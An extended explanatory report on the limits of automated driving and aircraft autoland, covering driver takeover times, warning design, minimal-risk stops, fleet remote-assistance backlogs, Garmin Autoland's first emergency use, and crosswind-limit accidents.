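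| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 361 m |

The regulators based these ranges on the car's braking distance because they expect the car to avoid the obstacle itself. The car may still ask the driver to take over afterwards, but it cannot rely on the driver to prevent the collision. Driver assistance systems do rely on the driver for this, including in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, where the alert came just before impact or not at all.

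A car that meets fog can gain time by slowing down, which it cannot do when it meets a stationary lorry. Suppose visibility suddenly falls to 60 metres. With half a second's delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from about 22 m/s (80 km/h). Slowing to that speed at 4 m/s² takes two seconds. During those two seconds the car is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see, but afterwards it can continue at 80 km/h while the driver prepares to take over.

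If the fog thickens gradually, the manufacturer can avoid even those two seconds by building in a margin:

margin = rate of change × (detection delay + warning time)

If visibility falls by 10 metres per second, a system with a two-second detection delay needs a margin of 120 metres to give a ten-second warning. With a limit of 200 metres, it would have to ask the driver to take over at 320 metres. It would therefore also ask drivers to take over on many days when visibility settles at 250 metres and never reaches the limit.

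The exits from a system's limits differ greatly in how much notice they allow:

| Exit | Source of the notice | Notice at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| End of the approved road | Map | Minutes |
| Nightfall | Clock | Hours |
| Road works reported 2 km ahead | Road operator | 67 s |
| Gradually thickening fog | Sensors, with a margin | 10 s or more |
| Stationary lorry detected at 150 m | Sensors | 5 s |
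| Load falling from the lorry in front | Sensors | Almost none |
| Glare that the system does not detect | None | None |

A system can warn a human in time in the first four cases. It has to deal with the lorry and the falling load itself, and brake before it asks for help. It can't warn of glare it doesn't detect, so safety there depends on a driver who is already watching, or on keeping the system off when glare is likely. Warning time also varies in automatic landing. A crew can learn of a rising crosswind minutes before touchdown, but the crew at Munich had only six seconds from the start of the steady deviation.

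### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers from Level 3 automation. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, the studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

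Four manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars give a much shorter mean time of 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues think this suggests that simulator results may not carry over to the road. The shorter time may also reflect the drivers' training, since manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained staff watching for trouble.

Two of the experiments in the review show how the circumstances affect takeover time:

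| Drivers | Activity | Traffic | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | None | Light | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Younger | None | Heavy | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Older | None | Heavy | 3.41 s | 1.39 s |
| Younger | Reading | Light | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Older | Reading | Light | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

The first three rows come from an experiment with urgent requests, in which heavy traffic added almost a second and age made no significant difference. In the other experiment, older drivers took 0.7 seconds longer. The experiments are hard to compare because the second used less urgent situations and had the drivers reading. Older drivers may react just as quickly in an emergency but take longer to put down a book and work out what is happening.

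The averages also obscure the slowest drivers, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If the older readers' times followed a lognormal curve, a common choice for such data, about 1 in 80 would be longer than ten seconds. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 1 in 1,000 beyond that point. With a million requests a year to drivers like these, roughly 12,000 responses would be late under the lognormal curve, compared with 1,000 under the bell curve.

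Adding a second kind of signal seems to help a little. In a third experiment, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.88 seconds when the car also vibrated. Adding sound to both brought no further gain (1.95 seconds).

#### Speed and quality

A driver can take over quickly but unsafely, for example by grabbing the wheel after one second and swerving into the next lane. Researchers therefore measure how hard drivers brake and steer and how close they come to a collision, as well as takeover time. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) calls takeover time "informative but incomplete" for this reason.

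Drivers also adapt to the time they have. Liang and colleagues find that people with more time generally respond later but drive better afterwards, while people with very little time respond quickly and tend to overreact. So a mean response time of two seconds in an experiment that allowed five does not show that three would be enough. The benefit levels off with much longer warnings, and drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm because they cannot yet see a reason for it.

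Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning time to each driver by predicting how long they will need to take over and adding a buffer. A driver reading a book might get nine seconds and one watching the road six. This could reduce needlessly early requests when the system has plenty of notice, as with a motorway exit. It would not help with a lorry detected five seconds ahead, because the warning could not come any earlier.

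#### What simulators leave out

Much of the evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can repeat a dangerous situation exactly without hurting anyone. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment at Delft University of Technology. Participants sat in a stationary simulator and worked on a memory task while the simulated car travelled at 100 km/h. The request to take over came seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before a potential collision.

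Each participant took over nine times, and every request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation began driving. They had also heard beforehand what the system could and could not do. A driver in a real car might go weeks without a request and forget what it looks like. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), which also used a Delft simulator and nine takeovers, tested takeovers only on straight roads, to reduce simulator sickness. Its results cannot show how well people take over in a bend, where a car that nobody is steering soon leaves its lane.

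The experiment with smells and sounds used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, long enough for people to become drowsy. But the participants had nothing to do except monitor the road, so the results may not apply to someone absorbed in a film.

Data from ordinary driving avoid these problems, but they often contain no signal from which to time a driver's response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many drivers who intervene in Level 2 assistance do so without any request, so the researchers instead measured how long before the logged disengagement the driver first acted. Such data can show how attentive drivers step in early, but not how quickly an inattentive driver would respond to an alarm.

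### Showing confidence continuously

A takeover request is a single alarm. The alternative is a display that continuously shows how well the system is performing, so that the driver can prepare to take over as the system's confidence falls.

In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers use a simulated automated car that drove through snow. One group saw a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself, and the other did not. Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less.

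In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath instead showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation then failed, these drivers kept a larger safety margin against collision than drivers without the symbol. They also rated the automation as more trustworthy. In both experiments, information about uncertainty helped people take over, but its effect on trust differed. This may be because a constant reminder of imperfection lowers trust, while an occasional symbol that proves right raises it.

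Both results depend on the display being accurate. In a simulator, the researchers decide when the automation will struggle and can program the display to match. On the road, software may miss a van hidden by glare without lowering its confidence score. A driver who had learned to look away when the display showed high confidence would then be worse off than a driver who had never used one.

### False alarms and trust

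When real problems are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms, and people may learn to ignore it. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students perform a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them watch for system failures. Overall performance suffered more when the alarm tended to sound falsely than when it tended to miss failures. False alarms made the students respond less readily when the alarm sounded and rely on it less when it was silent.

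Frequent false alerts do not always lead experienced professionals to ignore genuine ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning American controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored genuine alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert.

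The controllers could check each alert against the radar screens they were already watching. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road can do something similar. A Level 3 driver looking up from a film has to respond before knowing whether the takeover request is justified, and is probably closer to the students' position.

A quieter first stage could make false alarms less disruptive. One of the October proposals specifies that an advance notice to prepare does not start the handover. A car could then warn of possible fog 2 km ahead and request a takeover only if its own sensors confirmed it. If the fog had lifted, the driver would have looked up briefly and the car would have kept driving. Drivers might still learn to ignore these notices if the fog often failed to appear. Testing this would take months of ordinary driving, because a simulator session is too short for the habit to form.

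## What the system does when nobody takes over

A Level 3 driver may be asleep when the takeover request comes, and a driverless taxi has no driver to ask. The vehicle then needs a response of its own. On the road, the options run from the one that saves most of the journey to the one that saves least:

| Response | What the car needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue more slowly or with fewer functions | Enough working equipment for the easier task | Faster traffic behind |
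| Leave for a place inside the ODD, or a parking space | The ability to drive that far | More distance covered outside the limits |
| Stop at the roadside | A usable shoulder and a safe way across to it | A collision while changing lanes |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and steering on a bend | A collision from behind |

After some sensor faults, a car can reasonably keep driving under tighter limits. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Colwell and colleagues in which a car with a shortened detection range switches to a smaller ODD that its remaining equipment can handle. Suppose a fault cuts the range from 120 metres to 40. With a half-second delay before braking at 5 m/s², the car could stop within that range from about 64 km/h. That speed is fast enough for a city street, but on a motorway where lorries travel at 90 km/h, the slow car becomes a hazard.

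Leaving the road takes longer than stopping. At 60 km/h, a car needs three minutes to reach a motorway exit 3 km ahead. Driving on for that long is reasonable if the car is about to reach the end of its mapped area, but much less reasonable if fog has hidden the lane markings.

### Why a stop can be dangerous

A roadside stop usually requires at least one lane change, which a car with a failed rear sensor may be unable to make safely. Stopping in lane is less demanding. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. A car that brakes in a straight line on a bend leaves its lane, so an in-lane stop requires working steering and some information about where the lane goes.

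Several researchers from the teleoperation paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe. In guidance on remote operation quoted by Brettin and colleagues, BSI calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

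A stationary car is much more dangerous on a motorway because traffic approaches it faster. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but 147 metres from 130 km/h. The risk also grows the longer the car waits, because every driver who comes up behind it has to notice it in time.

Moving the car to the shoulder afterwards has its own risk. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin list ways in which it could go wrong: the remote operator loses the connection halfway, a fault makes the car swerve into a faster lane, or nearby drivers don't expect a stationary car to move. Whether moving is worthwhile depends on the wait:

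move if *t* > *m* / (*l* − *s*)

The car should move to the shoulder if *t* > *m* / (*l* − *s*), where *t* is the expected wait in minutes, *m* is the chance of a crash while moving, and *l* and *s* are the chances of a crash per minute in the lane and on the shoulder. With invented values of 1 in 1,000 for *m*, 1 in 5,000 for *l* and 1 in 200,000 for *s*, the threshold is about five minutes. The car should then stay where it is if police can close the lane in three minutes, but move if it must wait half an hour for a recovery lorry.

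A car that has stopped on the shoulder may be safer staying there even after it has fully recovered. Suppose it stopped for heavy rain that has since passed, and it must now pull straight out into a lane where lorries travel at 90 km/h. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 12.5 seconds to match their speed. A lorry gains about 156 metres on it in that time, so the lorry must brake unless it starts further back than that. Staying also carries risk, because the shoulder may become less safe as traffic changes.

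Moving to a safer place can be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over was a sensible default for most collisions, but here it caused further injury because the car did not detect that somebody was underneath it. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles the following month.

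### What the UN and Chinese rules require

The UN texts adopted in June 2026 specify when an automated driving system must reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), but not how or exactly where. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the draft guidance the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. The guidance's examples are stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. SAE uses the term more narrowly, giving stopping in lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from reaching an MRC.

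The manufacturer therefore has to justify the choice of stopping place in its safety case. In September, Canada proposed that the system be required to *select* a minimal risk condition (MRC) as well as attempt to reach it (GlobalAutoRegs). This would matter for a car that brakes wherever it is, even though there is a wide shoulder beside it.

China's GB 44721:2026 is more specific. GlobalAutoRegs summarises its requirements for a Level 3 system whose driver does not take over:

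- The system must be capable of changing lanes during the manoeuvre.
- It must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach.
- It must switch on the hazard lights and let the driver intervene at any point.
- The driver can use the system again only after restarting the powertrain.

A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The lane-change requirement is the most demanding because the car must detect traffic beside and behind it even while ending the trip. The restart rule prevents a driver who slept through a takeover request from immediately turning the system back on.

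Neither approach removes the in-lane stop, and no rule could, because brakes and steering can fail. But the UN's reporting rules may produce little data on how often such stops are dangerous. In an April 2026 proposal, SAE pointed out that the regulation does not require manufacturers to report an MRC reached in an unsafe location, and does not define "unsafe stop location" (GlobalAutoRegs). A car that stops just beyond a blind bend therefore counts as having reached its MRC successfully. In July the drafters removed wording about the chosen location from the guidance on failed MRCs, and agreed to work later on cases where a stopped vehicle's position might have contributed to a collision.

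The rules cover what happens after a stop in even less detail. Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave an MRC only once its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. The ISO standard always requires human involvement before the vehicle resumes driving, according to *Automated vehicles*. Neither describes how the vehicle should return to traffic, or what to do if it has lost only part of its equipment, such as a backup power supply.

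The draft Global Technical Regulation did cover one case by requiring a vehicle that has been in a collision to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, objected that this seems to assume help will arrive quickly, although emergency response times vary widely. The Cruise case is a strong argument for staying put, but there is a fair argument for an exception when a car would be left in a live lane on a remote highway.

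### Driving on outside the ODD

A car that has left its ODD still has to drive somewhere to stop, and it depends on much of the same software until it stops. A rule against all operation outside the ODD would also forbid this fallback.

UN drafters have not settled how much driving to allow. Their texts distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", such as a Level 3 driver, from those that do not. Earlier draft guidance suggested that the two could meet different standards when reaching an MRC. SAE disagreed and proposed stating that, after an ODD exit, both must aim to stop in a safe location while complying with traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs' summary). A separate proposal recommended postponing the explanation of any differences to the next drafting phase because the group had not fully explored them (GlobalAutoRegs).

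Britain raised further questions in September, including whether a feature should deactivate after an MRC or an ODD exit. It also set out three possible ways to record what a feature without a fallback user does after leaving its ODD (GlobalAutoRegs). If the log marks the feature as "off" when it leaves the ODD, an investigator may find that the car was moving with no recorded driver.

The compromise wording for the reporting guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, applies "outside the ODD" to "an ADS feature" rather than to the whole system. If a car leaves a motorway and its city feature takes over, the car as a whole has stayed within approved conditions, but a motorway feature that kept steering after the exit would be outside its own ODD.

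In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin propose the stricter rule that a car should perhaps not drive where its stopping manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road. This would prevent many bad stops, but a 5 km bridge without a shoulder could then close a 200 km motorway route to an automated lorry that would almost never need to stop there. At 80 km/h the lorry is on the bridge for under four minutes. If it needs an unplanned stop once in 1,000 hours, it would stop on the bridge about once in 16,000 crossings.

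Whether the manufacturer should let the car cross a bridge in automated mode probably depends on how much warning there is before the car has to stop. A slow fault or a forecast storm leaves time to clear the bridge, so the manufacturer could allow the crossing and require the car to continue to the far side. A sudden loss of steering leaves no time, so the risk is justified only if such failures are rare enough.

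### Remote assistance and its limits

Companies often have a person help a stranded car remotely. In *remote assistance*, the person gives the automated system information or advice, such as a marked path around an obstacle, but the system still does the driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over a radio link.

Brettin and colleagues ask whether a construction site where a car needs remote guidance is inside or outside the automated system's ODD. The system should not need help at a site inside its ODD, but if the site is outside, nobody has shown that the system can stop safely there when the connection fails. Extra network links make a failure less likely but cannot rule it out, because the manufacturer does not control the phone masts or how many people use them.

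Brettin and colleagues propose a separate "teleoperation ODD" as a remedy. The vehicle carries a dedicated system that only performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, and remote operation is permitted only where that system works. The safety argument then depends on equipment aboard the vehicle rather than on guaranteed network performance. ISO instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. Brettin and colleagues demonstrate their concept with an example, so the proposal still needs evidence that someone can build a stopping system that works in places where the main system cannot.

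Other researchers have proposed keeping a corridor clear in front of the vehicle, long enough for it to stop if the link drops. With half a second to detect the loss and braking at 5 m/s², the corridor has to be about 11 metres long at 30 km/h and 26 metres at 50 km/h. This protects whatever is ahead, but a driver following too closely could still hit the vehicle from behind.

#### The operator's view

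A remote operator with a working connection can still make a bad decision. *Automated vehicles* lists nearly 30 reasons for a stop, from flash ice and radio dead spots to passengers interfering with the controls. The operator has to find out which one applies, check that it has gone, and decide whether the car can return to traffic. Most of the information comes from the car, so if it stopped because its sensors failed, the operator may be relying on those same sensors.

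Kröger and Brettin examined five of these causes with groups of up to eight knowledgeable people, using yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. In most cases the car reached an MRC safely. In some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design, which suggests that someone outside the car may need to monitor it continuously. Many sequences ended with the car temporarily returning to the road to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system. The exercise is useful for finding awkward cases, but it gives no probabilities, so it cannot show how common they are.

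Countries give the operator different powers. In Germany, the operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and can suggest another. In Switzerland, if the system cannot leave an MRC by itself, only a driver who is physically present may move the car. The Swiss rule avoids the danger of a lost connection, but the car must stay where it is until a driver arrives.

### Driverless taxi fleets

In a fleet, one cause can stop hundreds of vehicles at once. If several stop on the same stretch of road, the shoulder may not have room for all of them.

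On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity and put out traffic lights across the city. Many Waymo taxis stopped at or near junctions with their hazard lights on, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. The company later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

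Such a backlog can stop most of a fleet. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes 20 seconds. If each car normally asks for help once an hour, five or six workers are busy at any time. Now suppose an outage makes each moving car ask every three minutes. The workers can answer 3,600 requests an hour, which is enough to keep only about 180 cars moving. The other 820 stand still, even though no car has broken down, no connection has failed, and each request on its own is a reasonable precaution.

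Hiring enough workers for the worst day would be expensive, so the cars need a way to cope when no one answers. Waymo said it would give its software information about regional power cuts, so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. Britain has suggested that the UN group consider requirements for how a system behaves when expected remote support does not arrive (GlobalAutoRegs). NHTSA has listed remote assistance among the possible topics for its updated voluntary guidance on automated driving, and is taking comments until the end of July 2027.

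Pausing the fleet in advance avoids many of these stops. Five days after the power cut, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a flash-flood warning. Flooding justifies an early pause because a car cannot easily tell whether brown water is 10 centimetres or a metre deep, and stopping in rising water may be worse than driving on. Cars already carrying passengers still have to finish their trips or find somewhere safe to let people out. An early pause also depends on a warning that covers the right streets.

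### Going around, diverting or landing anyway

An aircraft cannot pull over to the roadside as a car can. If an automatic landing goes wrong, the crew can go around (climb away for another attempt), divert to another airport, or continue and land.

Fuel limits the first two. Suppose an airliner reaches its destination with 1,600 kg above its final reserve, needs 1,000 kg to reach its alternative airport, and burns 400 kg on each new approach. The crew can go around once and still divert. After a second go-around, they can't reach the alternative without using the reserve. They then have to weigh the risk of landing beyond a crosswind limit against the risk of running out of fuel, even though the same limit was a sound reason to divert an hour earlier.

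The decision to go around also depends on height. A go-around started close to the ground may bring the aircraft onto the runway in an awkward attitude, and the automatic go-around was no longer available when the Munich crew wanted it. In an airliner, trained people make these choices, but Garmin's emergency autoland has to make them with nobody qualified on board.

#### How Garmin's system lands an aircraft

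The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains the sequence to controllers and pilots. A passenger or pilot can start Autoland with a button, and it starts automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, a period of unstable flight or a long spell without any input from the pilot. A delay of up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic start, lets the pilot cancel. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button cancels it at any later point.

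1. The system sets the transponder to the emergency code 7700 and announces the emergency by radio.
2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless there is high ground nearby, while it looks for an airport.
3. It searches within 200 nautical miles, or as far as the fuel allows if that is less, and ranks the airports it finds.
4. It flies there at least 1,000 feet above the terrain, repeating its intentions by radio.
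5. It follows a satellite-guided approach, uses a radio altimeter to time the flare, and lands.
6. It brakes to a stop on the runway and, in some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the system considers runway dimensions, wind, and rain or snow when it ranks airports, and it receives weather data by datalink. It is unlikely to choose an airport that is very busy, lacks air traffic services or has a steep approach.

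The system also has serious limitations. It cannot detect other aircraft and does not respond to collision-avoidance instructions. It may choose a runway that is not the one in use, and older software may choose one that is closed. It will not go around if something is blocking the runway. Controllers therefore have to clear other traffic out of its way.

The notice gives no maximum wind, but wind affects which airport the system prefers. Suppose one airport is 20 nautical miles away with a 28-knot crosswind, and another is 150 nautical miles away with an 8-knot crosswind. At 200 knots, flying to the second takes 39 minutes longer. The calmer runway gives a better chance of a good landing, but a pilot having a heart attack may not survive the delay.

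#### The landing near Denver

Autoland's first emergency use from start to finish took place on the same day as the San Francisco power cut. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency descent function engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The aircraft landed safely.

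The pilots chose to leave the system on, although neither was incapacitated. In King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says they did so because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, they did not know why the pressure had failed, and the system could only be fully on or fully off. They monitored it and were ready to take over. The operator cited the rule that lets a captain depart from any regulation to the extent an emergency requires.

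The aircraft's flight-manual supplement more narrowly restricts the system to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation" and prohibits its use in normal operations. The Air Current reports that the FAA also accepts activation by a partially incapacitated pilot. The agency said it was investigating.

The most detailed criticism is a reader's comment on Ryan's AVweb report, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Writing as someone who knows the area, the reader argues that the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes over high mountains with an unpressurised cabin, when conscious pilots could have turned west towards lower ground and descended almost at once. The comment is unverified, but a conscious crew without cabin pressure does usually need to descend quickly, whereas the priority for an unconscious crew is a suitable runway.

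The pilots had a stronger reason to leave the system on than that criticism suggests, because a loss of pressure can incapacitate a crew without their noticing. If they had switched it off and then passed out, they would have depended on it to restart automatically. But leaving it on had significant drawbacks. One of the pilots was heard saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone replied that changing it would require cancelling Autoland. The supplement also does not mention that the system cannot go around, so a crew relying on it might have expected the system to avoid a blocked runway.

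#### A limit when the alternative is a crash

Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, told The Air Current that the system is for a "post-catastrophic" event. Airliner autoland needs two or three sets of key equipment, and the target for large airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Garmin argued that meeting these requirements would make the system too expensive for small aircraft, whose passengers would otherwise have almost no chance after losing their only pilot. The FAA and EASA broadly agreed, though neither Garmin nor the FAA has specified which requirements the regulators relaxed.

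Some invented figures show why this is defensible when no pilot can take over, but not when one can. Suppose the system lands safely 95 times in 100 in a strong crosswind, while an untrained passenger would manage 5. If the system refused to land because of the wind, 90 more people would die in every 100 such flights with one person aboard. But if the same aircraft had a healthy pilot who lands safely 99,999 times in 100,000, using the system would be 5,000 times as dangerous as flying by hand.

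The equipment and the wind are identical in the two cases. Garmin's system can use a wind figure to help choose between airports, but not to decide against landing. The limit that matters is the supplement's limit on who is still able to fly. The software can detect that a pilot has stopped touching the controls or that the cabin has lost pressure. Over Colorado it correctly detected the pressure loss, but it did not measure whether the two people in masks could fly the aircraft.

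## Teaching pilots and drivers to respect the limits

Even trained airline pilots disagree about what some of the limits in their aircraft's manuals mean. In March 2008, an Airbus A320's wingtip struck the runway at Hamburg during a manual landing in a gusty crosswind. German investigators later asked 81 pilots from five airlines about the "maximum demonstrated crosswind", the strongest crosswind the manufacturer recorded in tests. About half regarded it as a limit and half as a guide.

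### The Hamburg crew and the survey

The crew had planned for a crosswind of 18 knots, gusting to 28, well within the manual's figure of 33 knots, gusting to 38. By the tower's last report, the crosswind had risen to 31 knots, gusting to 44. The steady wind was still 2 knots below the manual's figure, but the gusts were 6 knots above it.

Whether the crew should have gone around therefore depended on whether the gust figure was a limit. *Airbus A320 wingstrike at Hamburg Airport going around the world within hours* (Reuss, 2013) reports that the airline's manual prohibited crews from exceeding the specified values for steady wind and gusts. Where no gust limit existed, however, crews had to consider gusts only "whenever judged operationally significant". The Hamburg crew did not read the gust figure as a limit.

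The crew also had an easier runway available. According to Rosenkrans, the captain asked how many aircraft were going around, and the controller answered that half had in the last ten minutes. The controller offered runway 33, where the same wind would have given a crosswind of about 17 knots, gusting to 24, but the captain wanted to try runway 23 first. The crew landed on runway 33 after the wingtip strike.

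One survey question described almost the same situation. It asked pilots whether an aircraft may land when the manual's crosswind figure is 33 knots, gusting to 38, and the gusts across the runway reach 40. They could answer yes, if the gusts are not operationally relevant, no, that only the steady wind counts, or that they were not sure. Their answers differed widely. BFU investigators called the survey results evidence of "a considerable information deficit", according to FlightGlobal's *Crosswind limit clarity needed after A320 wing-strike*.

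The survey was small, and the pilots answered on the spot, without opening a manual. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who regard the figure as a limit could be 11 percentage points higher or lower than the survey found. But the exact share hardly matters. If an airline's pilots are evenly split and paired at random, half its crews will contain one pilot of each opinion, and they may discover the disagreement during final approach.

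Airbus added to the confusion by putting the figure in the manual's chapter on operating limitations. *A320, Hamburg Germany, 2008*, SKYbrary's summary of the investigation, lists the BFU's recommendations that Airbus move the figure elsewhere and label it as information, that EASA define the term, and that airlines set their own crosswind limits. The figure, which partly reflects the weather during a test period, would then no longer look like a limit, and pilots would have a separate crosswind limit to follow.

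EASA responded in June 2014 with a non-mandatory safety bulletin, 2014-20. The agency asked for clarity about gusts and encouraged airlines to base their limits on the demonstrated value unless the flight manual contains a stricter one. It also wanted realistic gusts in simulator training, and asked airlines to monitor the effects and adapt the training accordingly.

NLR sent a questionnaire to 115 airlines, and 36 replied. Of those, about 83% used their crosswind values as hard limits, and 67% had a procedure for calculating the crosswind. Only 58% of those procedures specified how to count gusts, so about 39% of the responding airlines gave their pilots a defined method for counting them. The airlines that didn't reply may well have been less careful.

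### Not knowing a limit, misapplying it and knowingly exceeding it

#### The Isle of Man, 2017

In February 2017 a Let L-410 with three passengers landed on the Isle of Man during a storm. The crosswind was gusting to 40 knots, about twice the 19.4 knots the manufacturer had demonstrated. According to the AAIB's *Let L-410 UVP-E, OK-LAZ* (2018), the operator had set no crosswind limit for landing. The only wind limit the crew used to judge the landing was 45 knots from any direction, which the operator had introduced for ground operations after wind blew another of its aircraft onto a wingtip while taxiing in 2007.

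A crosswind limit could have ruled out the flight before boarding. The crew had to be able to return to the island, and the forecast for that period was a steady 25-knot crosswind. Under the operator's manual, an airport was unsuitable for planning if the steady crosswind exceeded "the prescribed limitations", but the operator believed that no such limitation existed. In its internal report, the operator found the flight legal, except for landing in a wind above the ground limit, and commended the crew's skill.

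The AAIB read the same documents differently and concluded that the 19.4-knot figure was limiting because it appeared in the limitations section. The British and Czech aviation authorities agreed that the operator should have applied it. At Hamburg, however, the BFU had wanted a figure in the same kind of chapter treated as information, so it is hard to blame pilots for disagreeing about what the heading means.

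People outside the cockpit recognised the danger that day. Other operators cancelled six flights to the island, and controllers put fire vehicles on standby beside the runway. A controller reported gusts of 53 knots, then asked the crew whether they wanted to make an approach, and one of the pilots answered "of course". The cockpit recording contains no discussion of how the new wind might affect the landing.

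#### Orlando, 2024

The crew of a HondaJet, a small business jet, knew that their aircraft had a 20-knot crosswind limit. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, more than an hour before reaching Orlando they worked out that the gusts there exceeded that limit. They then consulted the operator's own crosswind limits and decided they could continue. They planned to check the wind on final approach and, if it was "out of limits", divert to a nearby airport with a better-aligned runway.

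The runway pointed almost due north, so the wind reports give these crosswinds:

| Time before landing | Source | Steady crosswind | Crosswind in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 minutes | Airport broadcast | 14 kt | 24 kt |
| 16 minutes | Pilot's summary of the airport's automatic reports | 13–14 kt | Left out |
| About 3 minutes | Tower | 20 kt | None reported |
| Shortly afterwards | Cockpit display | 18 kt | Not shown |
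| Under 1 minute | Tower | 18 kt | 23 kt |
| Crossing the runway threshold | Cockpit display | 17 kt | Not shown |

The NTSB's final analysis, *Loss of control on ground* (2026), found that 12 of the 14 automatic weather reports before the landing included gusts. The observation that matched the pilot's figure of 13 knots also included a gust of 24 knots. After touchdown the aircraft drifted left, ran off the runway and hit a sign, which damaged a wing. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's failure to keep control in gusts above the limit, and listed the incorrect crosswind calculation as a contributing factor.

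The plan to divert was sensible but too vague, because the crew had not settled which wind reading would trigger it. The pilot relied on the cockpit display, which is a poor guide to the wind near the ground and here showed a lower figure than the tower reported. If the crew had agreed to divert whenever the tower reported crosswind gusts above 20 knots, they would have ended the approach after the last report. Strictly, they should already have done so after the first broadcast.

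Other crews have relied on a single favourable reading. Before taking off from Aspen, Colorado, in 2022, a captain judged that the tailwind was within limits based on one instantaneous report of 10 knots. Other reports in the preceding half hour had reached 18 knots, gusting to 30, according to the NTSB (2024).

Staying within the limit does not guarantee a safe landing either. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on another HondaJet describes a crew who calculated a crosswind of 25 knots about half an hour before reaching Holland, Michigan, and about 17 knots from a newer weather report. The crew used the newest report, as NLR recommends, but their aircraft also ran off the runway.

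#### Different remedies

In another accident the NTSB examined, the pilot twice asked to land on a different runway, and controllers refused. The pilot landed on the original runway in crosswind gusts of about 24 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 20. The requests suggest that the pilot already recognised the problem, so another lesson on crosswind limits would probably have helped less than an airline policy, or a personal rule, of diverting when controllers refuse such a request.

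| Error | Example | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the limit | L-410, Isle of Man | One number, clearly labelled as binding |
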